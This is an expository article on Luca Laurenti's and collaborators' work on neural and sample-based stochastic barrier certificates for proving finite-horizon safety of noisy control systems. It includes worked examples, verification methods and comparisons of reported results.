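# Luca Laurenti's work on neural and data-driven barrier certificates for stochastic systems

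## What a stochastic barrier function proves

Luca Laurenti is a control theorist and tenure-track assistant professor at the Delft Center for Systems and Control, part of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. He has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford, and his TU Delft staff page, *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*, gives his background as stochastic systems, control theory, formal methods and artificial intelligence. In July 2025 the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I) in Turin appointed him director of its lab for robust and intelligent autonomous systems, a post he holds jointly with his Delft one, according to AI4I's *RIAS lab launched* (2025). His biography in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) still lists both posts.

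Part of Laurenti's research is about proving a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a noisy controlled system stays safe for a given time. His co-authors on this are Frederik Baymler Mathiesen and Simeon Calvert, who were both at TU Delft when the first of the papers came out, Licio Romao, Alessandro Abate, Rayan Mazouz, and Morteza Lahijanian of the University of Colorado Boulder. In their work, a physical or simulated system is safe as long as its state, such as the position and heading of a car, stays inside a chosen set. The proof does not show whether that set was a sensible choice.

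The main tool is the stochastic barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is low where the system starts and high where it must not go. If this number rises only slowly on average as the system runs, the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state soon.

### The system and the probability of staying safe

Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, describe the system by one equation:

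x[k+1] = F(x[k]) + v[k]

Here x[k] is the state at time step k, a vector of n real numbers. The continuous function F gives the next state without noise, and v[k] is random noise, drawn independently at each step from the same distribution. F includes the controller. If the controller picks the action π(x) in state x, and the system without noise moves from x to f(x, u) under an action u, then F(x) = f(x, π(x)). The same analysis therefore covers both linear controllers and neural networks. It assumes that the noise distribution is known, which is often not true in practice. Laurenti's later work drops this assumption and uses noise samples instead.

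The system's state must stay in the safe set S. The unsafe set U is everything outside S, and the initial set X₀ is the part of S where the system may start. For a horizon of H steps, probabilistic safety is the lowest probability, across all starting states in X₀, that x[0], x[1], …, x[H] all lie in S.

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, give an exact formula for this probability as a recursion that runs backwards in time. Let V_k(x) be the probability that a system in state x at step k is in the unsafe set at some step from k to H. At the final step, V_H(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. At any earlier step, V_k(x) is 1 if x is unsafe, and otherwise it is the expected value of V_{k+1} at the next state. After H rounds, the recursion reaches V₀(x), and 1 − V₀(x) is the probability that a system starting at x stays safe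 through step H.

This is hard to compute because each round requires an expectation at every point of a continuous set, which means uncountably many integrals, and the result of one round goes inside the integrals of the next. Working forwards is no easier, because Gaussian noise is no longer Gaussian after one pass through a nonlinear F, and after a few steps there is usually no closed formula for the distribution. Simulation can estimate the probability from one starting state quite well, but the goal is a proof that covers infinitely many starting states. So people settle for a lower bound on the probability that is certainly correct, and hope that it isn't too low.

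The guarantee covers only H steps because, under Gaussian noise, the probability of staying in a bounded safe set forever is zero. A Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so there is some p > 0 such that the state has at least probability p of leaving the set at every step, wherever it is. The probability of surviving k steps is then at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that an infinite horizon does make sense when the safe set contains a region that the state can never leave once it enters. The probability of staying safe is then the probability of reaching that region without first leaving the safe set. Unbounded additive noise rules out such regions.

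### The conditions, and why they give a bound

A stochastic barrier function B assigns a number to every state and satisfies four conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. B(x) ≤ η at every initial state. The number η is the initial level.
4. E[B(F(x) + v)] ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state, where E is the expected value over the noise v. The number c ≥ 0 is the growth allowance.

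Once B is chosen, η can be set to its largest value on the initial set, and c to its largest expected one-step increase over the safe set, or to zero if B never increases in expectation. Only the fourth condition involves the system's future state, and only one step ahead. The method is attractive because it reduces a claim about H steps of a complicated random process to a set of inequalities about a fixed function.

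If c = 0, the values of B along the system's path form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the present, is never above its present value. If c > 0, the expected next value may exceed the present value by up to c, and the sequence is usually called a c-martingale.

To get from the conditions to a probability, start the system at some x₀ in X₀ and freeze it the moment it leaves the safe set. Call the frozen process y[k]. Freezing changes nothing about whether the system gets out by step H, but it helps with the bookkeeping. While y[k] is safe, condition 4 says that the expected value of B rises by at most c in the next step. Once the process has frozen, B stays constant, and a rise of zero is also at most c. So the inequality holds at every step, and adding up H of them gives

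E[B(y[H])] ≤ B(x₀) + cH ≤ η + cH.

Now suppose the system left the safe set at some point. Then y[H] is sitting at the unsafe state where it froze, and B(y[H]) ≥ 1 by condition 2. How often can that happen? Markov's inequality answers this: a non-negative random quantity with average m is at least 1 with probability at most m. (If it were at least 1 more often than that, those cases alone would pull the average above m.) Condition 1 is there so that the inequality applies. The probability of leaving is therefore at most η + cH, whichever x₀ the system started from, and

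probabilistic safety ≥ 1 − (η + cH).

A barrier function that somebody has checked against the four conditions, together with this number, is a certificate.

This argument is much older than the work in Delft. In *Stochastic Stability and Control*, Kushner (1967) extended the Lyapunov functions that engineers use to prove stability to random processes, and derived bounds of this type. He did not give a general way to find a good B. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) introduced one for polynomial systems, using convex optimisation, in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. However, their stochastic barriers had to be supermartingales, with no allowance for growth in their expected value.

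Requiring c = 0 is a severe restriction. The bound is then 1 − η for every horizon, but under Gaussian noise the true probability of staying in a bounded set falls to zero as the horizon grows, so η would have to be at least 1 and the certificate would be useless. In the conference paper *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, which they followed with the journal article *Finite-time regional verification of stochastic non-linear systems* (2012), Steinhardt and Tedrake used Kushner's looser condition to search for barriers that may rise a little at each step. The freezing argument above is theirs, apart from notation.

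### An example by hand

Take a state that is a single number and drifts at random:

x[k+1] = x[k] + v[k],

where v is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is [−1, 1], the initial set is [−0.25, 0.25], and the horizon is 10 steps. Laurenti and Lahijanian use this system to compare methods, and it is small enough to do on paper.

Try B(x) = x². It is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever |x| ≥ 1, so the first two conditions hold. Its largest value on the initial set is 0.25², so η = 0.0625. For the growth allowance, expand the square:

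E[(x + v)²] = x² + 2x·E[v] + E[v²] = x² + 0 + 0.01.

The expected increase is 0.01 at every state, so c = 0.01. The certified probability is 1 − (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8375.

The system therefore stays in [−1, 1] for ten steps with probability at least 83.75% from any start in [−0.25, 0.25]. The true probability is 98.84%, so the certificate is correct but rather pessimistic. Each further step lowers the bound by one percentage point, and from the 94th step on it is negative and gives no information. The calculation used only the mean and variance of the noise, so the same certificate holds for any noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, even if it is not Gaussian.

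The choice of B matters a great deal, even here. B(x) = x⁴ also satisfies the first two conditions, and it is much flatter near the origin, which lowers the initial level to about 0.0039. But it is steep near the edge of the safe set. For Gaussian noise, the expected one-step increase is 0.06x² + 0.0003, which is largest at |x| = 1, so c = 0.0603. For a single step, x⁴ gives a slightly better bound than x², 0.936 against 0.928. For ten steps, x⁴ gives only 0.393, because the bound subtracts c once per step and the large c outweighs the low initial level.

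### How barriers were found before 2022

A person can guess a barrier for a one-dimensional random walk but not for a car model, so a computer has to search for one. It can search only within a family of functions for which it can check the barrier conditions.

Steinhardt and Tedrake used exponentials of the form exp(½xᵀMx) − 1, where M is a matrix to be chosen. Under Gaussian noise, the expected value of such a function has an explicit formula, which makes condition 4 manageable. The family is small because every barrier in it is a bowl with elliptical contours. Adding cubic or higher terms to the exponent doesn't help because they make the expected value infinite.

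The other family was polynomials, which are searched using sum-of-squares (SoS) optimisation. Every barrier condition requires some expression to be non-negative. Checking that a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is very hard in general. SoS optimisation instead requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, a stricter condition that guarantees it is non-negative. This is much easier to check because it comes down to finding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, a convex problem with efficient solvers.

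Most of the conditions only have to hold on part of the space, and a multiplier restricts them to that part. Suppose the unsafe set consists of the states where a polynomial s(x) is non-negative. The solver looks for a barrier B and a second sum of squares λ, the multiplier, such that B(x) − 1 − λ(x)s(x) is a sum of squares. On the unsafe set, λ(x)s(x) ≥ 0, so B(x) ≥ 1 there, while elsewhere B can be smaller. In the example above, s(x) = x² − 1, and with B = x² and λ = 1 the expression is zero, which counts as a sum of squares.

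Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) set out this method for discrete-time systems in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, and Laurenti's group compares its own work with their version. For Gaussian noise, they compute the expectation in condition 4 from the standard formulas for the moments of a normal distribution. They also let the permitted rise in condition 4 depend on the current value of B, which never gives worse bounds than a constant permitted rise. However, their solver minimises η + c instead of η + cH, which they call a heuristic that works reliably in practice. In the example, this heuristic would favour x⁴, for which η + c is 0.064, over x², for which it is 0.073, although x² gives a far better bound over ten steps.

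Polynomials of higher degree usually give tighter bounds, but they have more coefficients. A polynomial of degree 15 has 136 coefficients in two variables and 816 in three. Steinhardt and Tedrake ran into a further problem when they tried polynomial barriers in discrete time. Condition 4 contains B(F(x) + v), whose degree is the degree of B times the degree of F, so a barrier of degree 8 for a system with cubic dynamics produces polynomials of degree 24. F must also be a polynomial, so a car model with sines and cosines has to be approximated first.

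At low degree the bounds can be useless. Mathiesen and colleagues ran the SoS method on a two-dimensional polynomial system and got a certified safety probability of 0 at degree 4, 0.23 at degree 8 and 0.68 at degree 13. At degree 15 the method failed to produce a barrier. On a linear system, which is much easier, the probability went from 0.69 at degree 4 to 0.9998 at degree 15. The true safety of each system is the same at every degree, but the degree affects how well the polynomial can follow the shape of the unsafe set. The polynomial has to be at least 1 everywhere on that set and well below 1 on the initial set. If the unsafe set has an awkward shape, a low-degree polynomial that meets the first requirement will often be high elsewhere too, including over the initial set. Mathiesen and colleagues plotted their degree-8 barrier and found that B was below 1 only in a small region, and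 a certificate can be useful only for starting states in that region.

A weak bound can result from a poor search as well as from a limited family of functions. For the random walk above, Laurenti and Lahijanian report that an SoS search gives a bound of 0.001 at degree 2 and 0.8275 at degree 4. But x² has degree 2 and certifies 0.8375, so the search must have missed a better barrier within the family. A good barrier for the two-dimensional system is harder to find by hand, and Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti turned to neural networks as a more flexible family.

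## Neural networks as barrier functions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed function, often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and training adjusts the weights. A large enough network can closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, so it can follow an irregularly shaped unsafe set better than a low-degree polynomial can. Mathiesen and colleagues released their method for finding neural barriers as a preprint in June 2022 and later published it in *IEEE Control Systems Letters*.

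The drawback of this flexibility is that training doesn't guarantee a barrier. An SoS solver searches only among polynomials that satisfy the barrier conditions, so whatever it returns is a barrier. Training improves the network at sampled states, but the conditions must hold at every state. The method therefore trains a network first and checks it afterwards. The check is valid however well the training went, so a badly trained network gets a weak certificate or none, but never a false one. This section describes the check first because the training uses parts of it.

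### Checking a network

The check splits the state space into boxes. On each box, it uses CROWN, a 2018 method of linear bound propagation, to compute linear lower and upper bounds on the network B.

If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU's graph lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN replaces each ReLU with such a pair of lines and works backwards from the network's output to its input, until only linear functions of x are left.

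Three of the four barrier conditions are now easy to check. The lower function must be at least 0 on every box and at least 1 on every box that touches the unsafe set. η is the largest value of the upper functions on the boxes that cover the initial set. Each check is a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. On a box, the optimum is always at a corner, so a short formula gives it.

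Condition 4 is harder because it contains the average of a network over random noise, which has no closed formula. Mathiesen and colleagues treat F as an extra first layer of the network, so that CROWN can bound B(F(x) + v) as a function of x and v together. F doesn't have to be a polynomial for this, and sines and cosines are no obstacle. They also split the noise space into cells. For a box of states and a noise cell w, the upper bound has the form

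B(F(x) + v) ≤ a·x + b·v + d,

where a, b and d are different for each pair of box and cell. Let P be the probability that the noise falls in w, and let M be the integral of v times its density over w. The cell then contributes at most

(a·x + d)P + b·M

to the expected value of B at the next step. For Gaussian noise with independent components, P and M both have known formulas, so the averaging itself adds no error. All the looseness comes from the linear bounds.

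Summing over the cells gives a linear upper bound on the expected next value of B. Subtracting the linear lower bound on B(x) gives a linear upper bound on the expected one-step increase. The largest value of this bound over all the boxes in the safe set, or zero if that value is negative, is a valid growth allowance c.

### Splitting the boxes

Linear bounds can be very loose on a large box. A toy network with two ReLUs shows this:

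B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

On the box [−0.1, 0.1], the upper lines for the two ReLUs are 0.5x + 0.05 and −0.5x + 0.05, which add up to 0.1. The lower lines with α = 0 add up to 0. The bounds on |x| are therefore 0 and 0.1 across the whole box, a gap of 0.1. Splitting the box at zero removes the gap, because on each half one ReLU is linear and the other is zero.

The noise cells matter in the same way. Take the random walk from the previous section, whose noise has standard deviation 0.1, and start it at x = 0. The next value of B is then |v|. With a single noise cell from −0.5 to 0.5, the upper bound on |v| is the constant 0.5, and so is the bound on the expected increase. With two cells that meet at zero, each contributes 0.04, and the total of 0.08 is the right answer. (Noise beyond ±0.5 is so rare that it makes no visible difference.)

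The expected increase is largest at x = 0, so c is about 0.08, and the initial level is η = 0.25. B(x) = |x| is a valid barrier, but over ten steps it certifies 1 − (0.25 + 0.8), which is below zero, while x² certified 0.8375. The check is as tight as it can be here, so the weak bound comes from the choice of function. |x| has a sharp point at zero, where noise in either direction raises B, whereas x² is flat there. A larger network could approximate x² closely, but training would have to find the weights.

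Using small boxes everywhere would make the bounds tight, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and most of them would be unnecessary. In the toy example, only boxes near zero can affect c, because the expected increase falls from 0.08 at zero to 0.017 at |x| = 0.1 and to less than 0.002 at |x| = 0.2.

Mathiesen and colleagues therefore use a branch-and-bound scheme, which starts with a few large boxes and splits only those that could still affect the result. For condition 2, the scheme searches for the smallest value of B on the unsafe set. Each round cuts every remaining box in half. To choose the direction of the cut, the algorithm adds the absolute slopes of the lower and upper functions in each direction, multiplies the sum by the width of the box in that direction, and picks the direction with the largest product.

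The algorithm then discards any box that no longer touches the unsafe set. It also discards any box whose lower bound is greater than the smallest upper bound among the boxes, since the minimum cannot be there. The search ends when every lower bound is at least 1, which proves the condition, or when the remaining uncertainty about the minimum drops below a preset tolerance. The algorithm checks the other conditions with separate searches of the same kind, using a maximum instead of a minimum for η and c.

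### Training

The training loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, has two parts:

loss = (1 − κ) × violation + κ × (η + cH).

The violation term measures how far B falls below 0 at sampled states and below 1 at sampled unsafe states. The other term is the certified probability of failure, estimated from samples. Its weight κ starts at 1, and Mathiesen and colleagues multiply it by 0.97 after each of 150 rounds of training, so it ends near 0.01. At first, the loss therefore includes only the certified probability, which a network equal to zero everywhere would minimize. Later rounds raise this flat function where the conditions require it.

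A network that meets the conditions at the sampled states can still violate them between those states. To make this less likely, the loss uses the worst case over a small box of half-width ε around each sampled state, instead of the value at the state itself. Quick-to-compute versions of the same bounds give this worst case. Researchers had already used this idea, called certified adversarial training, to make image classifiers robust to small changes in their input.

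On the polynomial system, a larger ε gave a flatter barrier, with a smaller c but a larger η. The smallest ε that led to a valid barrier on this system was 0.00001, according to Mathiesen's doctoral thesis, *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (2026), whose fourth chapter reprints the letter with minor corrections.

The thesis also proves that if the small boxes covered the whole region, a violation term of zero would establish conditions 1 and 2 with no further check. But at ε = 0.00001, covering the region for the two-dimensional polynomial system would take about 40 billion boxes, and the preprint's training used only 250 sampled states at a time. The estimate of c during training is also only an average over 500 noise samples. The separate check is therefore necessary.

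### Results

The preprint has three test systems, all with a horizon of ten steps. The first is a linear model of a population with young and adult members. The second is the two-dimensional polynomial system from the previous section, whose initial and unsafe sets each consist of two separate pieces. The third is Dubins' car, a simple model of a car moving at constant speed, whose state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. Every neural barrier had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The table gives the certified lower bounds, including two comparisons that appear only in the thesis.

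| Method | Linear system | Polynomial system | Dubins' car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SoS barrier, up to degree 15 | 0.99976 | 0.681 | none |
| Neural barrier, branch-and-bound with CROWN | 0.99997 | 0.992 | 0.870 |
| Neural barrier, fixed grid with CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural barrier, fixed grid with Lipschitz constant | 0.825 | 0.792 | 0 |

The neural barrier offers little benefit on the linear system. It took a few hours to train and check on a desktop computer with a graphics card, while SoS took minutes and got nearly the same result. The neural barrier's flexibility helps more on the polynomial system, where the bound on the probability of failure falls from 0.32 to 0.008. For the car, SoS produced no useful barrier at any degree, mainly because it ran out of memory.

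The preprint's abstract describes the neural certificates as often "orders of magnitude larger" than those of existing methods. This is true only if one counts the cases where SoS certified zero. The published letter's abstract claims only that they are often tighter, which fits the numbers better. The SoS results also come from the group's own reimplementation of Santoyo and colleagues' method. Mathiesen and colleagues changed the linear system's parameters because the population grows without limit under the original ones.

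The last two rows of the table show that the results depend heavily on how the network is checked. CROWN certified nothing on the fixed grids, even though each had about 100,000 boxes. The Lipschitz method, which uses a single limit on how fast the network can change, did better on the same grids for two of the systems. Mathiesen doesn't explain this, and it is odd because the preprint's case for CROWN rests partly on the looseness of Lipschitz bounds. The good results come from combining CROWN with branch-and-bound.

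The networks are large by the standards of the field. According to the preprint, exact methods for checking neural barriers can handle only 20 to 30 units in two or three layers. But the systems have at most three state variables. Branch-and-bound delays the exponential growth in the number of boxes but doesn't stop it.

### When the state jumps out of the model

Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, some noise cells are infinite, and a linear bound may not exist on those cells. The preprint avoids this problem by setting B to zero outside a bounded region X that contains the safe set. The unsafe set is then only the part of X outside the safe set.

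This changes what the certificate proves. In the proof of the bound, the state is frozen when it leaves the safe set, and B must be at least 1 at that point. If the state jumps over the unsafe part of X and lands outside X, it is frozen where B is zero, and this exit is not counted as a failure. So 1 − (η + cH) is a lower bound on the probability that the state does not enter the unsafe part of X before it leaves X. The probability of staying in the safe set can be smaller.

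For Dubins' car, avoiding the unsafe part of X and staying in the safe set have different probabilities. The safe set requires both position coordinates to be within ±1.9 and the heading to be within ±π/2. The region X extends the position limits to ±2 but has the same heading limits, so a car that turns too far leaves X without entering its unsafe part. The car starts at (−0.95, 0) and moves 0.1 per step. It cannot reach a position limit of 1.9 in ten steps, whatever the noise, so its probability of avoiding the unsafe part of X is exactly 1. But its heading turns by about 0.105 radians per step, with noise of variance 0.01, and a short calculation gives about a 5% chance that it passes π/2 within ten steps. The probability of staying in the safe set is therefore about 0.95. The certified bound of 0.870 is below both probabilities, but the preprint's argument proves it only for avoiding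 the unsafe part of X.

The thesis version fixes the argument. It defines the unsafe set as everything outside the safe set, and B equals 1 on all of it. The printed formula would make B at least 1 on the safe set too, but the intended meaning is clear from the text. On an infinite noise cell, the largest value of B serves as a constant upper bound. This makes the result only slightly more conservative if the finite cells contain nearly all the probability.

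However, the thesis gives the same certified probabilities as the preprint to six decimal places, and the unsafe set in its test systems still ends at the edge of X. With the repaired definition, a good barrier for the car would have to rise towards 1 as the heading approaches π/2, because the next step will probably take the car out of the safe set. The result would be unlikely to stay at exactly 0.870272. The figures most likely predate the repair, so 0.870 should not count as a proven bound on the probability that the car stays in its safe set.

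### Neural networks as the system

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz et al., NeurIPS 2022), co-authored by Laurenti and Lahijanian, uses polynomial barriers for systems whose F is a neural network trained to predict the next state. Mazouz and colleagues enclose F between linear functions on pieces of the state space and pass these functions to an SoS solver, which could not handle the network directly.

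Their method worked for systems with several state variables and for networks with several layers and hundreds of units per layer. If the certified safety probability is below a required threshold, the method can also compute control actions that reduce the probability of becoming unsafe while changing the system's behaviour as little as possible. Because the barrier is convex, computing these actions is also a linear program. In Mazouz and colleagues' experiments, the added controller raised the safety probability significantly.

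### Other neural certificates

When the preprint came out, Mathiesen and colleagues knew of only one other neural certificate for stochastic systems, by Mathias Lechner and colleagues. That certificate proves that the state settles at an equilibrium with probability one, but it doesn't give the probability of staying safe for a given time. Lechner and the same three coauthors later developed a learner-verifier framework, in which one program trains a controller and a certificate, and another checks them (Chatterjee et al., 2023). States where the check fails go back into the training.

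These methods work in discrete time, while physical systems move continuously. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) show in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* that this difference can matter. In one of their examples, the average of a continuous process decays like e^(−t/2), while its discrete version with a step of 1 decays like 2^(−t). After ten time units, the discrete average is about a seventh of the continuous one. The polynomial system and the car that Mathiesen and colleagues tested are also discrete versions of continuous systems, though with a much shorter step of 0.1. Their certificates apply only to the discrete versions.

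Neustroev and colleagues replace the one-step condition with one on the certificate's expected rate of change. If the certificate is at most α at the start and at least β on the unsafe set, and its expected rate of change stays negative until the state reaches a target, then the state reaches the target without becoming unsafe with probability at least 1 − α/β. This bound does not depend on a time horizon or include a growth allowance. A second pair of certificate levels bounds the probability of staying in the target afterwards. The condition involves second derivatives of the network, so a ReLU network cannot be used.

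Other recent work extends the range of properties that certificates can prove. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) deals with ω-regular properties, which concern infinite runs of a system. One such property is that a robot keeps returning to its charging station.

Laurenti and Mathiesen, with Vertovec, Badings and Abate, also extended linear bound propagation to continuous time in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2026). A control barrier function proves that a controller can keep a noise-free system inside a set forever. In continuous time the proof depends on the function's gradient, so they compute linear bounds on the network's gradient as well as its output. They combine these with linear bounds on the dynamics to check the barrier condition on one box of the state space at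 a time, which lets them verify larger networks.

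## Barrier functions computed from noise samples

Checking a neural barrier requires a formula for the noise distribution, but engineers often have only measurements of the noise. *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (Mathiesen, Romao, Calvert, Abate and Laurenti, 2023) computes a barrier from noise samples instead.

The system is still x[k+1] = F(x[k]) + v[k]. F is known and piecewise affine, meaning that the state space consists of polyhedral pieces and F(x) = Ax + b on each piece, with A and b depending on the piece. The distribution of v is unknown, but N independent samples v₁, …, v_N are available. Because F is known, each observed transition gives one sample, v[k] = x[k+1] − F(x[k]).

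With confidence 1 − δ, the probabilistic safety is at least 1 − (η + cH). This lower bound, the certified safety, accounts for the noise that the system will meet in operation. The confidence is needed because an unlucky draw of samples can make the noise look milder than it is, and the certificate may then be false. The probability of such a draw is at most δ. Mathiesen and colleagues use δ = 10⁻⁹, which they call the gold standard in aviation and autonomous driving. Even at that confidence, a certificate of 0.995 still allows five failures in a thousand runs.

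### Replacing the average

Computing the expected value in condition 4 requires the noise distribution, so Mathiesen and colleagues replace the condition with a stricter one that contains no expected value.

Suppose 0 ≤ B ≤ M everywhere. Choose a small ε and set the margin ν = εM/(1 − ε). The new condition is that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the noise v satisfies

B(F(x) + v) + ν ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state x.

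To see that this implies condition 4, fix a safe state x and let p be the probability that the inequality holds there, so p ≥ 1 − ε. When it holds, the next value of B is at most B(x) + c − ν. When it fails, the next value is at most M. Therefore

E[B(F(x) + v)] ≤ p(B(x) + c − ν) + (1 − p)M ≤ B(x) + c − pν + (1 − p)M.

The second step uses B(x) + c ≥ 0. Since p ≥ 1 − ε, the last two terms add up to at most −(1 − ε)ν + εM. This bound is zero because ν is chosen to offset the rare cases in which B rises to M.

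### The scenario program

The new condition still refers to the unknown distribution, but now only through the probability of an event, and the scenario approach can handle that. It imposes the inequality on every sample. The program minimises η + cH subject to the first three barrier conditions, the bound B ≤ M, and the sampled constraint

B(F(x) + vᵢ) + ν ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state x and for every sample vᵢ.

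A new noise value may break this inequality at some safe state. The probability of this, called the violation probability, depends on the barrier and so on the samples. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that for a convex program with d decision variables and a unique solution, the violation probability exceeds ε with probability at most

δ = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

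This is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, where d is the number of barrier parameters plus two, for η and c. It appears because at most d samples determine the solution of such a program. Removing the others would not change the solution, so they work rather like a test that it has passed.

The program still has infinitely many constraints because there are infinitely many states. Mathiesen and colleagues make it finite by choosing a barrier that is itself affine on each of ℓ pieces. For each pair of pieces and each sample, the states that start in the first piece and land in the second form a polyhedron. On that polyhedron, both sides of the sampled constraint are affine in x, so the constraint has the form a·x ≤ b for every x with Gx ≤ g. This holds if there is a vector λ ≥ 0 with Gᵀλ = a and gᵀλ ≤ b, because then a·x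 = λᵀGx ≤ λᵀg ≤ b. Linear programming duality gives the converse. The entries of a and b are linear in the barrier's parameters, so a single linear program can find both the parameters and all the λ vectors. Its size grows in proportion to Nℓ².

### A ceiling on the certificates

The margin ν limits how good a certificate can be, because c must be at least ν unless B ≥ 1 on the whole safe set, which makes the certificate useless. If c were smaller than ν, we could start at a safe state with B < 1 and apply the same sampled noise value at every step. By the sampled constraint, B would fall by at least ν − c each time. It would stay below 1, so the state would stay safe and the constraint would keep applying. After enough steps B would be negative, which condition 1 forbids.

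No useful certificate can therefore exceed 1 − Hν. Because M must be at least 1, this limit is about 0.995 for H = 10 and ε = 0.0005, which is also the highest safety probability that Mathiesen and colleagues report.

The program gives a stronger guarantee than the one they derive from it. With confidence 1 − δ, each new noise value satisfies the inequality at every safe state with probability at least 1 − ε, so all H values do so with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. When all H values satisfy it, B rises by at most c − ν per step and never exceeds η + H(c − ν). If the certificate 1 − (η + cH) is positive, this bound is below 1, so the state cannot have become unsafe. Any positive certificate therefore implies a safety probability of at least (1 − ε)^H, which is 0.995 in the example, even if the certificate is only 0.6.

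In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) obtain a bound of this form from a different kind of barrier, which requires the state to stay in a set under every sampled disturbance. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with an error rate and a confidence.) In one of their examples, ε = 0.01 gives a probability of at least 0.9509 of staying safe for five steps, with 99.9% confidence.

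The same reasoning shows where the scenario program fails. If some sequence of at most H sampled noise values takes the system from an initial state to an unsafe one, B must rise from η to 1 in increases of at most c − ν. Then η + cH is greater than 1 and the certificate is useless, however improbable the sequence. This happens with the random walk from the first section, which can go from 0.25 to the edge of the safe set in ten steps of 0.075, each less than one standard deviation of the noise. The scenario program would certify nothing for this walk with any barrier, while x² certifies a safety probability of 0.8375.

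### How many samples it takes

Wu and colleagues use a standard sufficient condition for the number of samples:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

The number of samples required grows only logarithmically with 1/δ, as Mathiesen and colleagues emphasize, but it grows almost in proportion to the number of pieces in the barrier. At ε = 0.0005, going from δ = 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ adds about 28,000 samples. A barrier with 126 pieces in two dimensions has three parameters per piece, so d = 380 and the condition requires about 1.6 million samples, of which 1.5 million are due to d. The exact binomial formula lowers the total to about a million.

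### Comparison with sample averages

The more obvious way to use samples is to replace the expected value in condition 4 with an average over them and add a margin τ for the error. This is called sample average approximation. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, choose the number of samples with Chebyshev's inequality, which requires

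N ≥ (variance bound)/(τ²δ).

In their room temperature example, a variance bound of 0.005, τ = 0.015 and δ = 0.005 give 4,445 noise samples. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives 22 billion. However, their method works without knowledge of F. It uses transitions observed from sampled states, and covers the states in between using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the functions involved can change. This also takes a lot of data, since the example needs about a million sampled states, each with its own 4,445 transitions.

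Mathiesen and colleagues compared the two approaches on three systems over ten steps. A random walk that starts within 0.5 of the origin has to stay within 2.5, a drone has to keep its speed below 10 units, and a vehicle has to stay on the road through a gust of wind. The sample average method used polynomial barriers of degree 4. The figures are means of 100 trials, with δ = 10⁻⁹ for the scenario method and 10⁻⁶ for sample averages.

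| System | Pieces | Scenario: safety | Time (s) | Sample average: safety | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 7 | 0.769 | 0.096 | 0.910 | 0.249 |
| Drone | 33 | 0.995 | 4.84 | 0.950 | 1.18 |
| Vehicle | 18 | 0.618 | 1.44 | 0 | 2.14 |
| Vehicle | 126 | 0.994 | 9.06 | 0 | 2.14 |

According to the paper's text, the scenario method performs best on every measure for the random walk and the drone. The table contradicts this, since the scenario bound on the random walk is lower and the run on the drone took four times as long.

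The drone result is weak evidence about which method finds better barriers. Mathiesen and colleagues state that sample averaging could certify at most 0.95 in these experiments, because a smaller margin would have needed too many samples. Both methods therefore reached their maximum on the drone, and the difference between 0.995 and 0.950 comes from their margins. The vehicle result is more impressive, but the methods compared there differ in the type of barrier, piecewise affine or polynomial, as well as in how they use samples.

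The low figure for the random walk comes from the worst sample. The 2024 follow-up paper gives a noise standard deviation of 0.01 for its version of this system. If the value was the same here, the largest of the roughly 150,000 samples would be about 0.045. A barrier that rises evenly from 0 at |x| = 0.5 to 1 at |x| = 2.5 then rises by 0.0225 in the worst step, and

1 − 10 × (0.0225 + 0.0005) = 0.77,

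very close to the reported 0.769. An average over the noise doesn't have to pay for the largest jump at every step. But the certificate is positive, so the direct argument above already gives 0.995 for the random walk, and for the vehicle with 18 pieces too.

### Non-linear systems

*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to systems whose F is not piecewise affine. On each piece, linear bound propagation encloses F between a lower and an upper affine function. The barrier must then satisfy the sampled constraint for every next state that these bounds allow.

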